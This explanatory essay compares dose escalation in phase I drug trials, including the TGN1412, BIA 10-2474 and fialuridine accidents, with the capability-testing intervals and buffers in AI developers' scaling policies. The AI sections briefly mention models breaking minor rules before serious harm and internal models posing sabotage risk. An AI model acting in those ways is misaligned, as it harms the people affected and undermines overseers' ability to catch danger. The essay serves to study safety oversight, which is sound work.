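Few trials doubled the dose until toxicity appeared before Simon and colleagues' paper. Koyfman cites a review by Dent and Eisenhauer in which only three of 46 cytotoxic drug trials published from 1993 to 1995 did so. Accelerated designs then became popular in first-in-human trials of targeted drugs, but never in phase I cancer trials as a whole. *Comparing intrapatient dose escalation to other dose-finding designs* cites a review of trials from 2012 to 2014 in which 12 of 161 trials with rule-based designs (7%) used accelerated titration.

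Li and colleagues treated titration designs as a separate category in their review of trials from 2020 to 2022, but the three most common methods were 3+3, the continual reassessment method and BOIN. Figures from different reviews aren't strictly comparable. Many phase I trials test combinations or new uses of familiar drugs. Investigators in those trials already know roughly what dose to start at, so they have little reason to accelerate.

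Investigators who still use the design often limit it to doses they have strong reason to think are low. An example is a trial of CC-3, a colorectal cancer antibody that binds to both tumour cells and immune cells. *Protocol of a first-in-human clinical trial* (2024) sets the first dose at 50 micrograms and plans one patient per level, with up to two more if the safety committee wants more data. The committee chooses each new dose after 21 days of observation. The accelerated phase ends at 800 micrograms, even if nobody has had a side effect. It ends earlier if a patient has an adverse event of grade 2 or worse, unless the event clearly has a cause other than the drug.

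The main risk with CC-3 is cytokine release syndrome, an inflammatory reaction that can occur when a drug activates immune cells. Investigators must therefore wait at least 72 hours before giving a second patient the same dose. After the switch, patients start at the last dose that proved safe in the accelerated phase, then move up in the second week to the dose that triggered the switch. Results from the single patients treated earlier thus help set a lower first dose for later patients, which the original designs did not do.

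A trial of OS2966, an antibody that surgeons deliver directly into brain tumours, has an even shorter accelerated phase. *Convection-Enhanced Delivery of a First-in-Class Anti-β1 Integrin Antibody* (2020) describes five planned concentrations in modified Fibonacci steps, with accelerated titration only for the first two.

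## When are large dose steps dangerous, and what do regulators ask for?

Investigators who limit the accelerated phase to doses they think are low are relying on a judgement about the drug. After reviewing 36 trials, Dancey and colleagues described which kinds of drug suit large dose steps and which do not.

### Which drugs suit large steps

A suitable drug belongs to a widely studied chemical class. Its absorption and clearance probably vary little between patients, and its side effects are unlikely to be severe or irreversible and are easy to monitor and treat. A new formulation of paclitaxel would qualify, and so would an antibody that caused little toxicity in animals. Dancey and colleagues also include drugs whose toxicity varied so much between animal species that investigators chose a very low first dose. This last example is less convincing, because when toxicity varies that much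 between species, the first dose is probably too low, but nobody knows how far away the limit is.

Large dose steps do not suit a drug whose toxicity rises steeply with dose, such as 9-aminocamptothecin. Dancey and colleagues also advise caution if the drug may cause severe, irreversible harm, if animals died in testing from unexplained causes, or if the dose or blood level that produces an effect varies widely.

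If patients are likely to differ widely, investigators need more of them at each dose, because one patient's response is a poor guide to the next patient's. If toxicity rises steeply with dose or could destroy an organ, they need smaller dose steps. An accelerated design with double steps uses both smaller cohorts and larger steps, but a drug may be suitable for only one of these changes.

Investigators have to apply these criteria before the trial, using animal tests and experience with related drugs. Three early trials that went badly wrong show how much such evidence can miss. None used an accelerated titration design or enrolled cancer patients, and they failed for different reasons.

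### TGN1412: a first dose that was already too high

TGN1412 was an antibody that activated T cells, a type of immune cell, through a receptor called CD28. Researchers hoped such antibodies could treat autoimmune diseases and cancer. The review *TGN1412* describes how the developer, TeGenero, set the antibody's first human dose. Weekly doses of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight had seemed harmless in monkeys. The first volunteers received 0.1 mg per kilogram, 500 times less.

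The trial took place in London on 13 March 2006. Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the six in intensive care, describe their illness in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Five had severe headaches that began about an hour after the infusion. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill with cytokine release syndrome, and their lungs and kidneys were failing. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

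The UK regulator found no error in how the drug had been made, diluted or given. Its report, quoted in *UK clinical trial disaster*, attributed the reactions to an unpredicted biological action in humans. Later research explained why the earlier tests had been reassuring. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that in laboratory animals, a type of T cell that restrains immune reactions quickly brought the activation under control. Tests on human blood samples were also misleading. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* explains that the antibody activates only T cells that have recently touched other cells in the body's tissues, so T cells circulating in the blood do not respond.

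No rule about dose steps could have prevented this, because the trial never reached a second dose. An expert group convened by the UK government calculated that the first dose had occupied 86% to 91% of the volunteers' CD28 receptors. *Toward experimental assessment of receptor occupancy* reports a lower figure of about 45% to 80%, based on laboratory measurements. Even the lower estimate is far too high for a first dose. Developers of antibodies that stimulate a receptor now typically aim to occupy well under 10%, according to *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma*.

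The antibody's later history also suggests that the starting dose was the main mistake. According to *In or out of control*, it returned to trials under the name TAB08, first at very low doses in healthy volunteers and then in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. That review describes TAB08 as a re-engineered version, but *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells to Low-Dose CD28 Superagonist* treats it as the same antibody with a new name. If it is the same, people could tolerate the drug when investigators started at a low enough dose.

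If the infusions had been two or three hours apart, one man would probably have fallen ill instead of six. They were ten minutes apart, so the eighth began about 70 minutes after the first, and nearly everyone had received the drug by the time the first headaches appeared. The expert group recommended that such trials dose one person first, then wait long enough for any reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*.

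### BIA 10-2474: steps that failed to shrink

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474 as a possible treatment for nerve pain. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down a cannabis-like molecule the body makes. The research company Biotrial ran the first human trial in Rennes, France, and one healthy volunteer died in January 2016. The French medicines agency, ANSM, then appointed 12 outside experts, whose findings are in ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016).

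The first dose was cautious, at about 1/400 of the human equivalent of a dose that had caused no harm in animals. Volunteers initially took single doses, in eight levels from 0.25 to 100 mg, without serious side effects. Other volunteers then took daily doses for ten days, with six people on the drug and two on placebo at each level.

| Daily dose | Increase | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | – | No serious side effects |
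| 5 mg | 100% | No serious side effects; a dose of this size blocks FAAH almost completely |
| 10 mg | 100% | Two volunteers had brief episodes of blurred vision |
| 20 mg | 100% | No serious side effects; exposure began to rise faster than the dose |
| 50 mg | 150% | Five of six fell ill, and one died |
| 100 mg | 100% | Planned but never given |

One volunteer went into hospital on the evening of the fifth day at 50 mg and was brain-dead three days later. The other five took their sixth dose the next morning, before doctors had the first volunteer's test results. Four of them also developed neurological symptoms, and two still had problems, mainly with coordination and memory, when they left hospital.

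The last increase was the largest in the sequence. ANSM's experts called it too abrupt and thought it had probably contributed significantly to the accident. They said common sense favours smaller steps towards the end, and recommended that investigators avoid multiplying the dose by a constant factor where possible, or at least reduce the factor as they approach the highest dose.

The volunteers' exposure to the drug probably rose by even more than 150%, because the body seems to have cleared it less efficiently at high doses. In one set of animal results, a tenfold increase in dose raised exposure about twentyfold. Blood measurements from the 20 mg group might have revealed the problem in time, but the protocol allowed the investigators to choose each dose using measurements from two levels below, so they chose 50 mg using results from the 10 mg group.

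Side effects gave almost no warning of the toxicity. Twenty-four people had taken repeated doses of up to 20 mg, and the only possible neurological sign was the blurred vision at 10 mg, which lasted 10 to 30 minutes each time. The investigators discounted it, and it did not recur at 20 mg. The experts wrote that the toxicity appeared "as if something gave way". A switch rule based on moderate side effects would have had very little to trigger it, and larger groups at the lower doses would not have helped if the danger began only above those doses.

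The volunteers' enzyme measurements were a better reason to stop. Animal data had suggested that blocking FAAH completely in people would take 10 to 40 mg, but about 5 mg was enough. Raising the dose to 50 mg could hardly increase the intended effect, but it could leave more of the drug free to bind to other proteins in the brain, which the experts considered the most likely cause of the damage. They thought the investigators should have revised the planned doses once they had human results.

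The case also exposes a weakness in the criteria of Dancey and colleagues, because a familiar drug class is reassuring only if the new drug shares the properties that made the earlier ones safe. Companies had developed around ten other FAAH blockers without seeing this kind of harm, but BIA 10-2474 was much less selective. It blocked other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed to block FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for one of Pfizer's drugs.

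Other criteria would have counted against it. Its effect on FAAH went from nothing to almost complete over an unusually narrow range of concentrations. Dogs developed lung damage that the experts could not explain. A monkey died while receiving rising doses, and the company's records gave no specific explanation. But the experts saw nothing in the animal results that should have kept the drug out of human trials, because the worst effects occurred at extremely high doses. An investigator who refused large steps for every drug with an unexplained animal death might have avoided the accident, but would also have slowed many harmless trials.

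Smaller steps might not have prevented the harm. The experts concluded that it depended on the cumulative dose. Single doses of 100 mg had caused no serious harm, and neither had ten daily doses of 20 mg, 200 mg in total. The people who fell ill had taken 250 or 300 mg in five or six days. A 40% step to 28 mg would still have given volunteers 280 mg over ten days, which could have been harmful if only the total mattered. But they would have had longer to clear the drug, so the harm might have been milder or might not have occurred.

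### Fialuridine: harm that came after months

Fialuridine was an antiviral drug for hepatitis B. Earlier trials had given it for four weeks at most. In 1993, the US National Institutes of Health began a trial in which 15 patients were to take it for 24 weeks. McKenzie, Fried and colleagues reported in 1995 that one patient's liver suddenly failed in the 13th week. The investigators immediately stopped the drug for everyone, but seven patients developed severe liver damage. Five died, and the other two survived after liver transplants.

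Fialuridine did its damage slowly, and stopping the drug did not reverse it. These were bigger problems than the size of the dose steps or the number of patients per dose. Waiting a few hours between volunteers would have protected most of the men in London, but fialuridine would have required a wait of about three months.

Rapid escalation would make this kind of harm worse, as with nivolumab's late side effects, because more people would be on higher doses by the time anyone noticed it. Slower designs are not much better at finding late effects because, as Le Tourneau and colleagues note, patients with advanced cancer seldom stay in any phase I trial for long.

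### Drugs that activate the immune system

The problem that TGN1412 posed has become common in cancer research. T-cell engagers are antibodies that bind to a T cell with one arm and a tumour cell with the other, so that the T cell attacks the tumour cell. Activated T cells release cytokines, signalling molecules that can activate other immune cells, which then release more cytokines. The reaction can therefore grow out of proportion to the dose, and a modest dose increase may turn a fever into a life-threatening illness.

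Developers try to avoid repeating the London accident by starting extremely low. They estimate the lowest dose likely to have any biological effect in people, called the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), rather than relying only on the highest dose that seemed harmless in animals. For ERY974, a T-cell engager, the developers estimated the dose at which the peak blood level would produce 10% of the maximum cell-killing effect in laboratory tests. This gave 4.9 nanograms per kilogram, while the animal toxicity data gave 3.2. They chose 3 nanograms per kilogram, according to *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*.

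The two methods can also give very different starting doses. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* describes a T-cell engager for brain tumours with a predicted effective dose of 0.6 mg per kilogram. Dividing that by ten, a customary safety factor, would give a starting dose of 0.06 mg per kilogram. The MABEL method gave a dose 1,040 times lower than that, at which the drug would occupy about 0.17% of its target receptors.

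Such a low start makes the standard design very slow. The brain tumour drug's starting dose would be about 10,400 times lower than its predicted effective dose. With 40% dose increases and three patients per level, a trial would treat 84 people before it reached the effective dose. With dose doubling and one patient per level, it would treat 14. Investigators therefore have a strong reason to use accelerated titration for a type of drug that seems badly suited to it.

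They have done so for a long time. One of the 36 trials that Dancey and colleagues reviewed used design 4 with intrapatient escalation to test H22xKi-4, an antibody that links Hodgkin lymphoma cells to immune cells. Another used a modified version of design 4, without intrapatient escalation, to test EMD 273066, an antibody joined to the immune-stimulating molecule interleukin-2.

Newer trials of T-cell engagers add more safeguards. As described earlier, the CC-3 trial sets a fixed end to its single-patient phase, and the PF-07260437 trial lowers the maximum dose step after early toxicity.

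With these drugs, a severe reaction can begin within hours, so treating one patient at a time lets investigators stop after a bad dose has harmed only one person. With classical chemotherapy, it mainly reduces the number of people who receive too little. Larger dose steps don't limit harm in this way, so an investigator could still treat single patients but use smaller steps, especially near the dose at which laboratory tests predict strong T-cell activation.

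### What the European guideline requires

The European Medicines Agency first issued guidance on first-in-human trials in 2007, after the London accident. It revised the guidance after the Rennes trial, and the draft drew on lessons from that trial, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA First-In-Human Trial Proposals Focus On Dosing, Non-Clinical Data, Study Design*. The final version, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), took effect in February 2018 and covers both healthy volunteers and patients.

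The guideline sets no general limit on the size of a dose step. The company or institution responsible for the trial must state in the protocol the largest dose increase it will allow between cohorts and the maximum number of cohorts. It must base the steps on an estimate of how steeply toxicity or other effects rise with dose, and on how uncertain that estimate is. It must also consider whether doctors could reliably detect a side effect before it became serious or irreversible. If exposure may rise faster than dose, the agency advises considering smaller steps, particularly later in the trial.

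Every part of a trial also needs a maximum exposure. For healthy volunteers, this should generally stay within the range expected to produce the drug's intended effect. Investigators setting the limit should also consider whether the drug has already blocked its target completely. Under the 2017 guideline, Biotrial would have needed a special justification for testing BIA 10-2474 at ten times the dose that blocked FAAH almost completely.

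The agency expects one person in each cohort to receive the first dose alone, or alongside one person on placebo. The others start after a period of observation, which depends on how the drug behaves and how much investigators know about it. The agency calls this sentinel dosing and applies it to both single and repeated doses. Investigators need a clear scientific reason to depart from it.

Sentinel dosing would have made a great difference in London but perhaps little in Rennes, where nobody became seriously ill until the fifth day. Suppose one Rennes volunteer had started a day before the other five and fallen ill first. If the trial had stopped that evening, the others would have taken four doses (200 mg) instead of six (300 mg), which might have spared some of them. A single dose followed by a day's observation would probably have shown nothing, but a gap of a week would have been much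 safer.

Before a new cohort starts, the investigators must review results from the previous one. They must also recheck all earlier cohorts for side effects that appeared after the last decision. They may not shorten the planned review without submitting a formal change to the protocol. In Rennes, these rules would have required the investigators to examine side effects, blood levels and enzyme measurements from the 20 mg group before choosing the next dose, although the agency accepts less complete blood and enzyme data in some cases.

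For healthy volunteers, dosing must stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two severe reactions in the same cohort, even if they affect different organs. The agency also advises investigators to consider rules based on moderate reactions, the same kind of evidence that ends an accelerated phase. Under the Rennes protocol, by contrast, the trial would end only if four of the eight people in a cohort had severe reactions.

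Even the stricter rule depends on someone suspecting the drug. ANSM's experts found that Biotrial had not at first considered a link between the drug and the first volunteer's illness. If investigators attribute a reaction to something else, a stopping rule may not take effect until another person is harmed. The original accelerated designs allow investigators to do this for a first moderate side effect.

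### Different rules for cancer patients

Regulators are less strict about dosing in cancer trials. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for a maximum tolerated dose (MTD) in healthy volunteers, but accepts this aim in patients. Patients with advanced cancer may also take more than the highest dose tested in animals if investigators can justify it. For details, the agency refers to ICH S9, the international guideline on cancer drugs that the FDA published in 2010.

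Of the official guidelines, ICH S9 comes closest to stating the condition that makes accelerated titration safe. It advises investigators to consider steps smaller than a doubling if severe toxicity rises steeply in animals or if no milder sign comes before it, which implies that doubling is a normal option for other cancer drugs. For biological drugs that stimulate the immune system, it recommends considering a starting dose based on the minimally anticipated biological effect level (MABEL).

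This advice is sound, but investigators can follow it only if animal tests reveal the danger. In London, the monkeys tolerated a dose that seemed to leave an ample safety margin. In Rennes, tests in four species did not predict the brain damage. Investigators should therefore treat a lack of warning signs in animals as weak evidence of safety, especially if the drug's target behaves differently in people.

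The FDA has sometimes set exact limits on dose steps for an individual trial, as it did for OVI-117 in 2012. Those limits were mostly stricter than Simon and colleagues' original rule. The steps had to shrink after the first moderate side effect instead of the second, although the later steps could be slightly larger.

FDA guidance on cancer drugs from 2024 encourages companies to compare several doses instead of automatically taking the MTD from the first trial into later ones, because many newer drugs work well at lower doses. This weakens one argument for acceleration. If a dose well below the MTD may be the best one, investigators have more reason to treat several patients at that dose, rather than just one, before moving higher.

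## How have AI developers set the distance between safety checks as models scale?

Before a drug trial starts, investigators must state how far they may raise the dose between patient reviews. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote comparable rules for themselves. Each promised to test for dangerous abilities whenever the effort behind a model's training had grown by a set multiple. By mid-2026, all three had removed the multiple from their rules.

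### Measuring the size of a step

Scaling means making AI models more capable, either by spending more computation on training or by improving training methods. A rule that counted only computation would leave out improvements in methods, so Anthropic (2023) wrote its rule in terms of effective compute, which is roughly the computation a developer would have needed to train the same model without those improvements. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given level of performance, a training run of unchanged size counts as twice as much effective compute.

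In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and that better training methods had added the equivalent of another 2.8-fold a year. It informally estimated that enhancements made after the main training run, such as further training on specific tasks and better software tools, had added about another threefold a year. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year.

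Investigators know a drug's dose before anyone takes it, but developers can only estimate effective compute from how well a model performs. Anthropic's 2023 method used general measures, such as how accurately the model predicted unfamiliar text. In 2024 it planned to use tasks closer to the risks, such as coding and science, and to estimate how much more computation the older model would have needed to do equally well. Anthropic called this an open research question. Effective compute, the counterpart of dose, is therefore partly a measure of the model's response, and developers who choose different tasks could get different figures for the same model.

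A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's 2024 thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon.

### Anthropic's rule of September 2023

The first version of Anthropic's policy is the closest that any AI company has come to a dose-escalation rule. Anthropic acknowledged that it might overshoot a threshold because models come in discrete sizes and serious testing takes time. To guard against this, it would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also make the tests easier to trigger, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the point where a model triggered them and the threshold itself.

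A separate rule required tests every three months, whether or not effective compute had grown. It was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and new tools, which can make a model more capable without a new training run.

If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level were ready, training could continue once they were switched on. These safeguards were mainly security measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If they were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. What happened next depended on the findings:

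- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the threshold, staff would write new tests and revise the policy before training resumed.
- If the model was close, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place.
- If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would immediately restrict access to the weights. Senior managers would decide whether to delete them, and the policy would then change to prevent a repeat, for example through more frequent tests.

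Declaring a test too cautious resembles an investigator's decision to attribute a patient's first moderate side effect to another illness. It avoids needless delays, but it also lets people who want to continue explain away a real warning. Anthropic required a thorough analysis and a board-approved change to its policy before training could resume on those grounds.

### How much protection the buffer gives

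In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the test at one check. If its effective compute is 1 at that check, a fourfold increase puts it at 4 by the next. If the true buffer is 6x, the threshold is at 6, and the model is still below it by a factor of 1.5. If the buffer is only 3x, the threshold is at 3, and the model has exceeded it by a third before anyone receives a warning.

The same calculation works for any interval. The table shows where the model could be, at worst, when the test first triggers.

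| Increase between tests | True buffer 6x | True buffer 3x | True buffer 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3x below threshold | 1.5x below | At threshold |
| 4x | 1.5x below | 1.3x above | 2x above |
| 6x | At threshold | 2x above | 3x above |

The buffer has to be larger than the interval between checks, just as the gap between moderate and dose-limiting toxicity has to be larger than the dose step. Anthropic's 6x buffer would be large by the standards of cancer drugs, since even chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide had a gap of just under fivefold. But the drug's gap was estimated from patients, whereas the 6x buffer was a design target for tests of abilities that no model yet had.

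Most overshoots would be smaller than the worst case, and in many cases the rule would produce none. Suppose a model is equally likely to be at any point in the interval, on a log scale, when the test first triggers. If the true buffer is 3x, the model would be past the threshold about 21% of the time with a 4x interval, 39% with a 6x interval, and never with a 2x interval.

A buffer could easily shrink from 6x to 3x. Anthropic noted that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a model can do, because a more skilled user may get more out of it than the testers did. If the testers' methods make a model look like one with half its effective compute, the test triggers late by a factor of two, which halves the buffer. Enhancements made after a model passes its tests also shrink the buffer. At the threefold yearly rate that Anthropic estimated, they would halve it in under eight months.

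The remaining factor of 1.5 was meant to let training continue while staff ran the tests. This may leave them little time. If a training run lasts 120 days at a steady pace and a check falls on day 30, the model will have used 1.5 times as much computation by day 45 as it had at the check. In the worst case, staff would have 15 days to finish testing before the model reached the threshold.

### Shorter and longer intervals at other companies

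OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval than Anthropic's policy, published three months earlier. OpenAI would test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. This 2x interval almost matches the double step in accelerated titration.

OpenAI's framework gave no figure for a buffer and relied on forecasts instead. Restrictions would apply as soon as staff predicted that a model would reach a given level of risk, even before a test confirmed it. In one hypothetical scenario, staff discover a much better way of prompting a model and predict that the next model will reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk within six months. Development of the next model then stops until OpenAI has adequate protections. Checks spaced only by training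 compute would miss such a discovery, because better prompts need no additional training.

Google DeepMind chose the longest interval. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised that its warning tests would leave an adequate buffer for the gap between rounds, but did not say how large the buffer would be. By the arithmetic above, it would have to exceed 6x.

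The three companies chose intervals of 2x, 4x or 6x by judging how much testing was practical and how much change was tolerable. None based its interval on data about how quickly dangerous abilities develop, whereas Simon and colleagues estimated gaps from past trials.

Much could go unnoticed between checks even at Anthropic's middle figure, a fourfold increase. At the average rate for 2018 to 2024, excluding post-training enhancements, a fourfold increase took nearly seven months and a doubling a little over three. A fourfold increase is also equivalent to two consecutive doublings with no observation between them, though the NM21-1480 trial planned dose steps of almost that size.

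The multiple also measures average progress, so a model's general performance could improve at the expected rate while its skill at one dangerous task improved much faster. The multiple does not show whether the warning tests would detect this in time. Anthropic recognised part of the problem when it warned that performance might not rise in proportion to computation during a run. It also suggested that higher safety levels might need tests at every doubling, or a larger buffer.

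### What Anthropic changed in 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the 4x interval but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. It said the three-month schedule had led its teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This objection to frequent checks is reasonable, because a quick test that misses a dangerous ability gives less protection than a slower one that finds it. Similarly, a dose review is of little use before patients have had time to react.

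The new rule also worked in two stages. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model, meaning that it had at least four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated enhancements. If not, it needed no further tests unless the executive in charge of the policy asked for them. Because each model was compared with the last fully tested one, Anthropic could not avoid full testing indefinitely by releasing a series of slightly better models.

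Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer, writing that the science of testing was not mature enough to say precisely how large a buffer should be. Instead, staff would informally forecast how much a model's results might improve through further training and better techniques before the next round of tests.

The old 6x buffer could have been too small for the longer calendar interval in any case. If enhancements contribute a 3x gain per year, they contribute about 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. A model could also gain almost 4x in effective compute over the same period, which would bring the total to about 5.3x under the three-month schedule of 2023 and 6.9x under the new six-month one.

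Another change made the policy stricter by moving the burden of proof towards those who wanted to continue. In 2023, a model stayed at its existing safety level unless it triggered a warning test. From 2024, Anthropic had to make the case that the model was far enough below each threshold, and if it could not, it would act as if the model had passed that threshold. Anthropic also stopped fixing the tests in advance, because predefined tests might miss new risks or turn out to be too cautious. This left outsiders without a preset number for judging the decision.

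Anthropic revised its scaling policy in March 2025 to add thresholds and again in May to narrow the security standard. The revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required full testing after a 4x increase in compute or six months of enhancements, so the compute interval remained in place for nearly two and a half years after its introduction.

### From test intervals to regular reports

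Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy on 24 February. The version in force from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains no compute interval. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Each report describes the models' abilities, their safeguards and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

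Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or from automated AI research. The company judges what counts as significant under both rules, which set deadlines for publishing an analysis rather than points in training at which staff must run tests.

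A calendar rule allows larger steps between tests when progress speeds up. If effective scale grows 35-fold a year, it grows about 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. If the pace doubled, so that each year brought two years' worth of progress, it would grow 5.9-fold in three months and 35-fold in six. A rule requiring tests at every 4x increase in effective scale would then require more frequent tests. Anthropic's additional analyses may compensate under a calendar rule, but only if staff notice the faster progress and judge it significant.

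Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The competition argument does not explain why the company stopped testing at fixed multiples of compute, since a developer can test often without pausing. A more relevant reason is Anthropic's statement that it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

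The original commitment to pause had drawn much of the attention. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes it as a promise to stop developing and deploying models if adequate protections were not ready before the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the rewrite, predicted that the move away from hard commitments would upset some people. It also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. The 2024 version of the policy contains this warning.

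### OpenAI, Google and the European code

OpenAI had already dropped its 2x interval. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testing depends mainly on plans to release a model. The framework covers every leading model that OpenAI intends to release, internal AI agents that are a substantial advance on earlier ones, and updates that prove unexpectedly capable. Staff test a model during development if forecasts suggest it could pose a severe risk before release.

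The framework's list of changes does not mention the interval. The closest thing to a reason is OpenAI's remark that advances in reasoning, where models work through a problem at length before answering, could unlock new abilities with less training. OpenAI added that more frequent releases called for automated tests that could keep up. If abilities increasingly come from sources other than the main training run, a multiple of training compute becomes a less reliable guide to when testing is due. Effective compute could in principle include these sources, but Anthropic had found no good way to measure them and used calendar time instead.

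Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also ties full testing to releases. Google tests a new leading model before first releasing it to outside users, and tests later versions again if a material increase in ability could undermine the earlier safety judgement. To detect such increases, staff compare versions after each completed round of later training, using ordinary benchmarks and sometimes simplified warning tests.

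Google has kept a buffer but has not specified its size. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the dangerous levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach one of those levels between full assessments. If progress is too fast for the buffer, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds. This is sensible, because the right buffer depends on how much a model can change between tests. But Google does not commit to either response or define what rate of progress would be too fast. It may also adjust an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if staff conclude that the model is still far from the dangerous level.

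The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lets developers choose how far apart to space some safety tests. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must run tests lighter than a full risk assessment at "trigger points" that they define and justify, based for example on time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. They must also complete a full assessment before putting a model on the European market and, with some exceptions, update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

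OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it follows the code. It describes automated tests before release and "appropriate safety margins", but no compute interval. As an example of a margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks.

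| Rule | Compute interval | Calendar interval | Size of buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4x | 3 months | 6x |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2x | None | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6x | 3 months | No figure |
| Anthropic, 2024-25 | 4x | 6 months | No figure |
| OpenAI, 2025 | None | None | No figure |
| EU code, 2025 | Optional | Optional for tests; 6 months for reports | No figure |
| Google, 2026 | None | None | No figure |
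| Anthropic, 2026 | None | 3 to 6 months, for reports | No figure |

### Rules for testing and limits on scaling

None of these intervals limited the size of the next model. Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, the company could plan a model with 64 times the effective compute of the last one if it ran tests at 4x and 16x along the way and again at the end. A patient who receives 64 times the previous dose, however, does not pass through the lower doses first, so investigators can observe the effects of those doses only by giving them to someone.

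Developers limited scaling through rules about what they had to do after a bad result. Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to stop training if a warning arrived before the safeguards were ready. Under the 2024 version, if a model needed stronger security, the company could not train any equally or more capable model until that security was in place. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches the "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

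The last of these rules became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI based this conclusion on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments.

A capability threshold is also less final than a maximum tolerated dose (MTD), because a developer that reaches one may continue past it if its safeguards are good enough. An early warning is valuable mainly because it gives the developer time to build those safeguards. The buffer therefore needs to be long enough to prepare them, and a multiple of compute does not directly measure that time.

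Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies allowed a smaller step in one case. If tests showed that a model was just below a threshold, the executive in charge could limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. The policies did not require this limit or specify a smaller figure, and the 2026 policy does not include the provision.

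## Do AI systems give warning before they become dangerous?

Doubling a drug's dose is reasonably safe only if moderate side effects appear at doses well below those that cause severe ones. AI development has two rough counterparts to a moderate side effect. A model may manage parts of a dangerous task before it can complete the whole, or it may break minor rules before it does anything seriously harmful. Either sign would make large early steps safer, provided developers notice it and respond before the next step.

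### Forecasting abilities from scale

Researchers first argued about whether partial ability would be visible. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and progress looked gradual when researchers gave partial credit.

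Suppose a task has 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself 20 times). At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 67% of the time. An attacker needs the whole task to work, so the danger could arrive suddenly. But testers who scored the steps separately would see the model improving before then.

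More recent forecasts mostly track the length of tasks that models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation METR, timed skilled people on mainly software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They defined a model's time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

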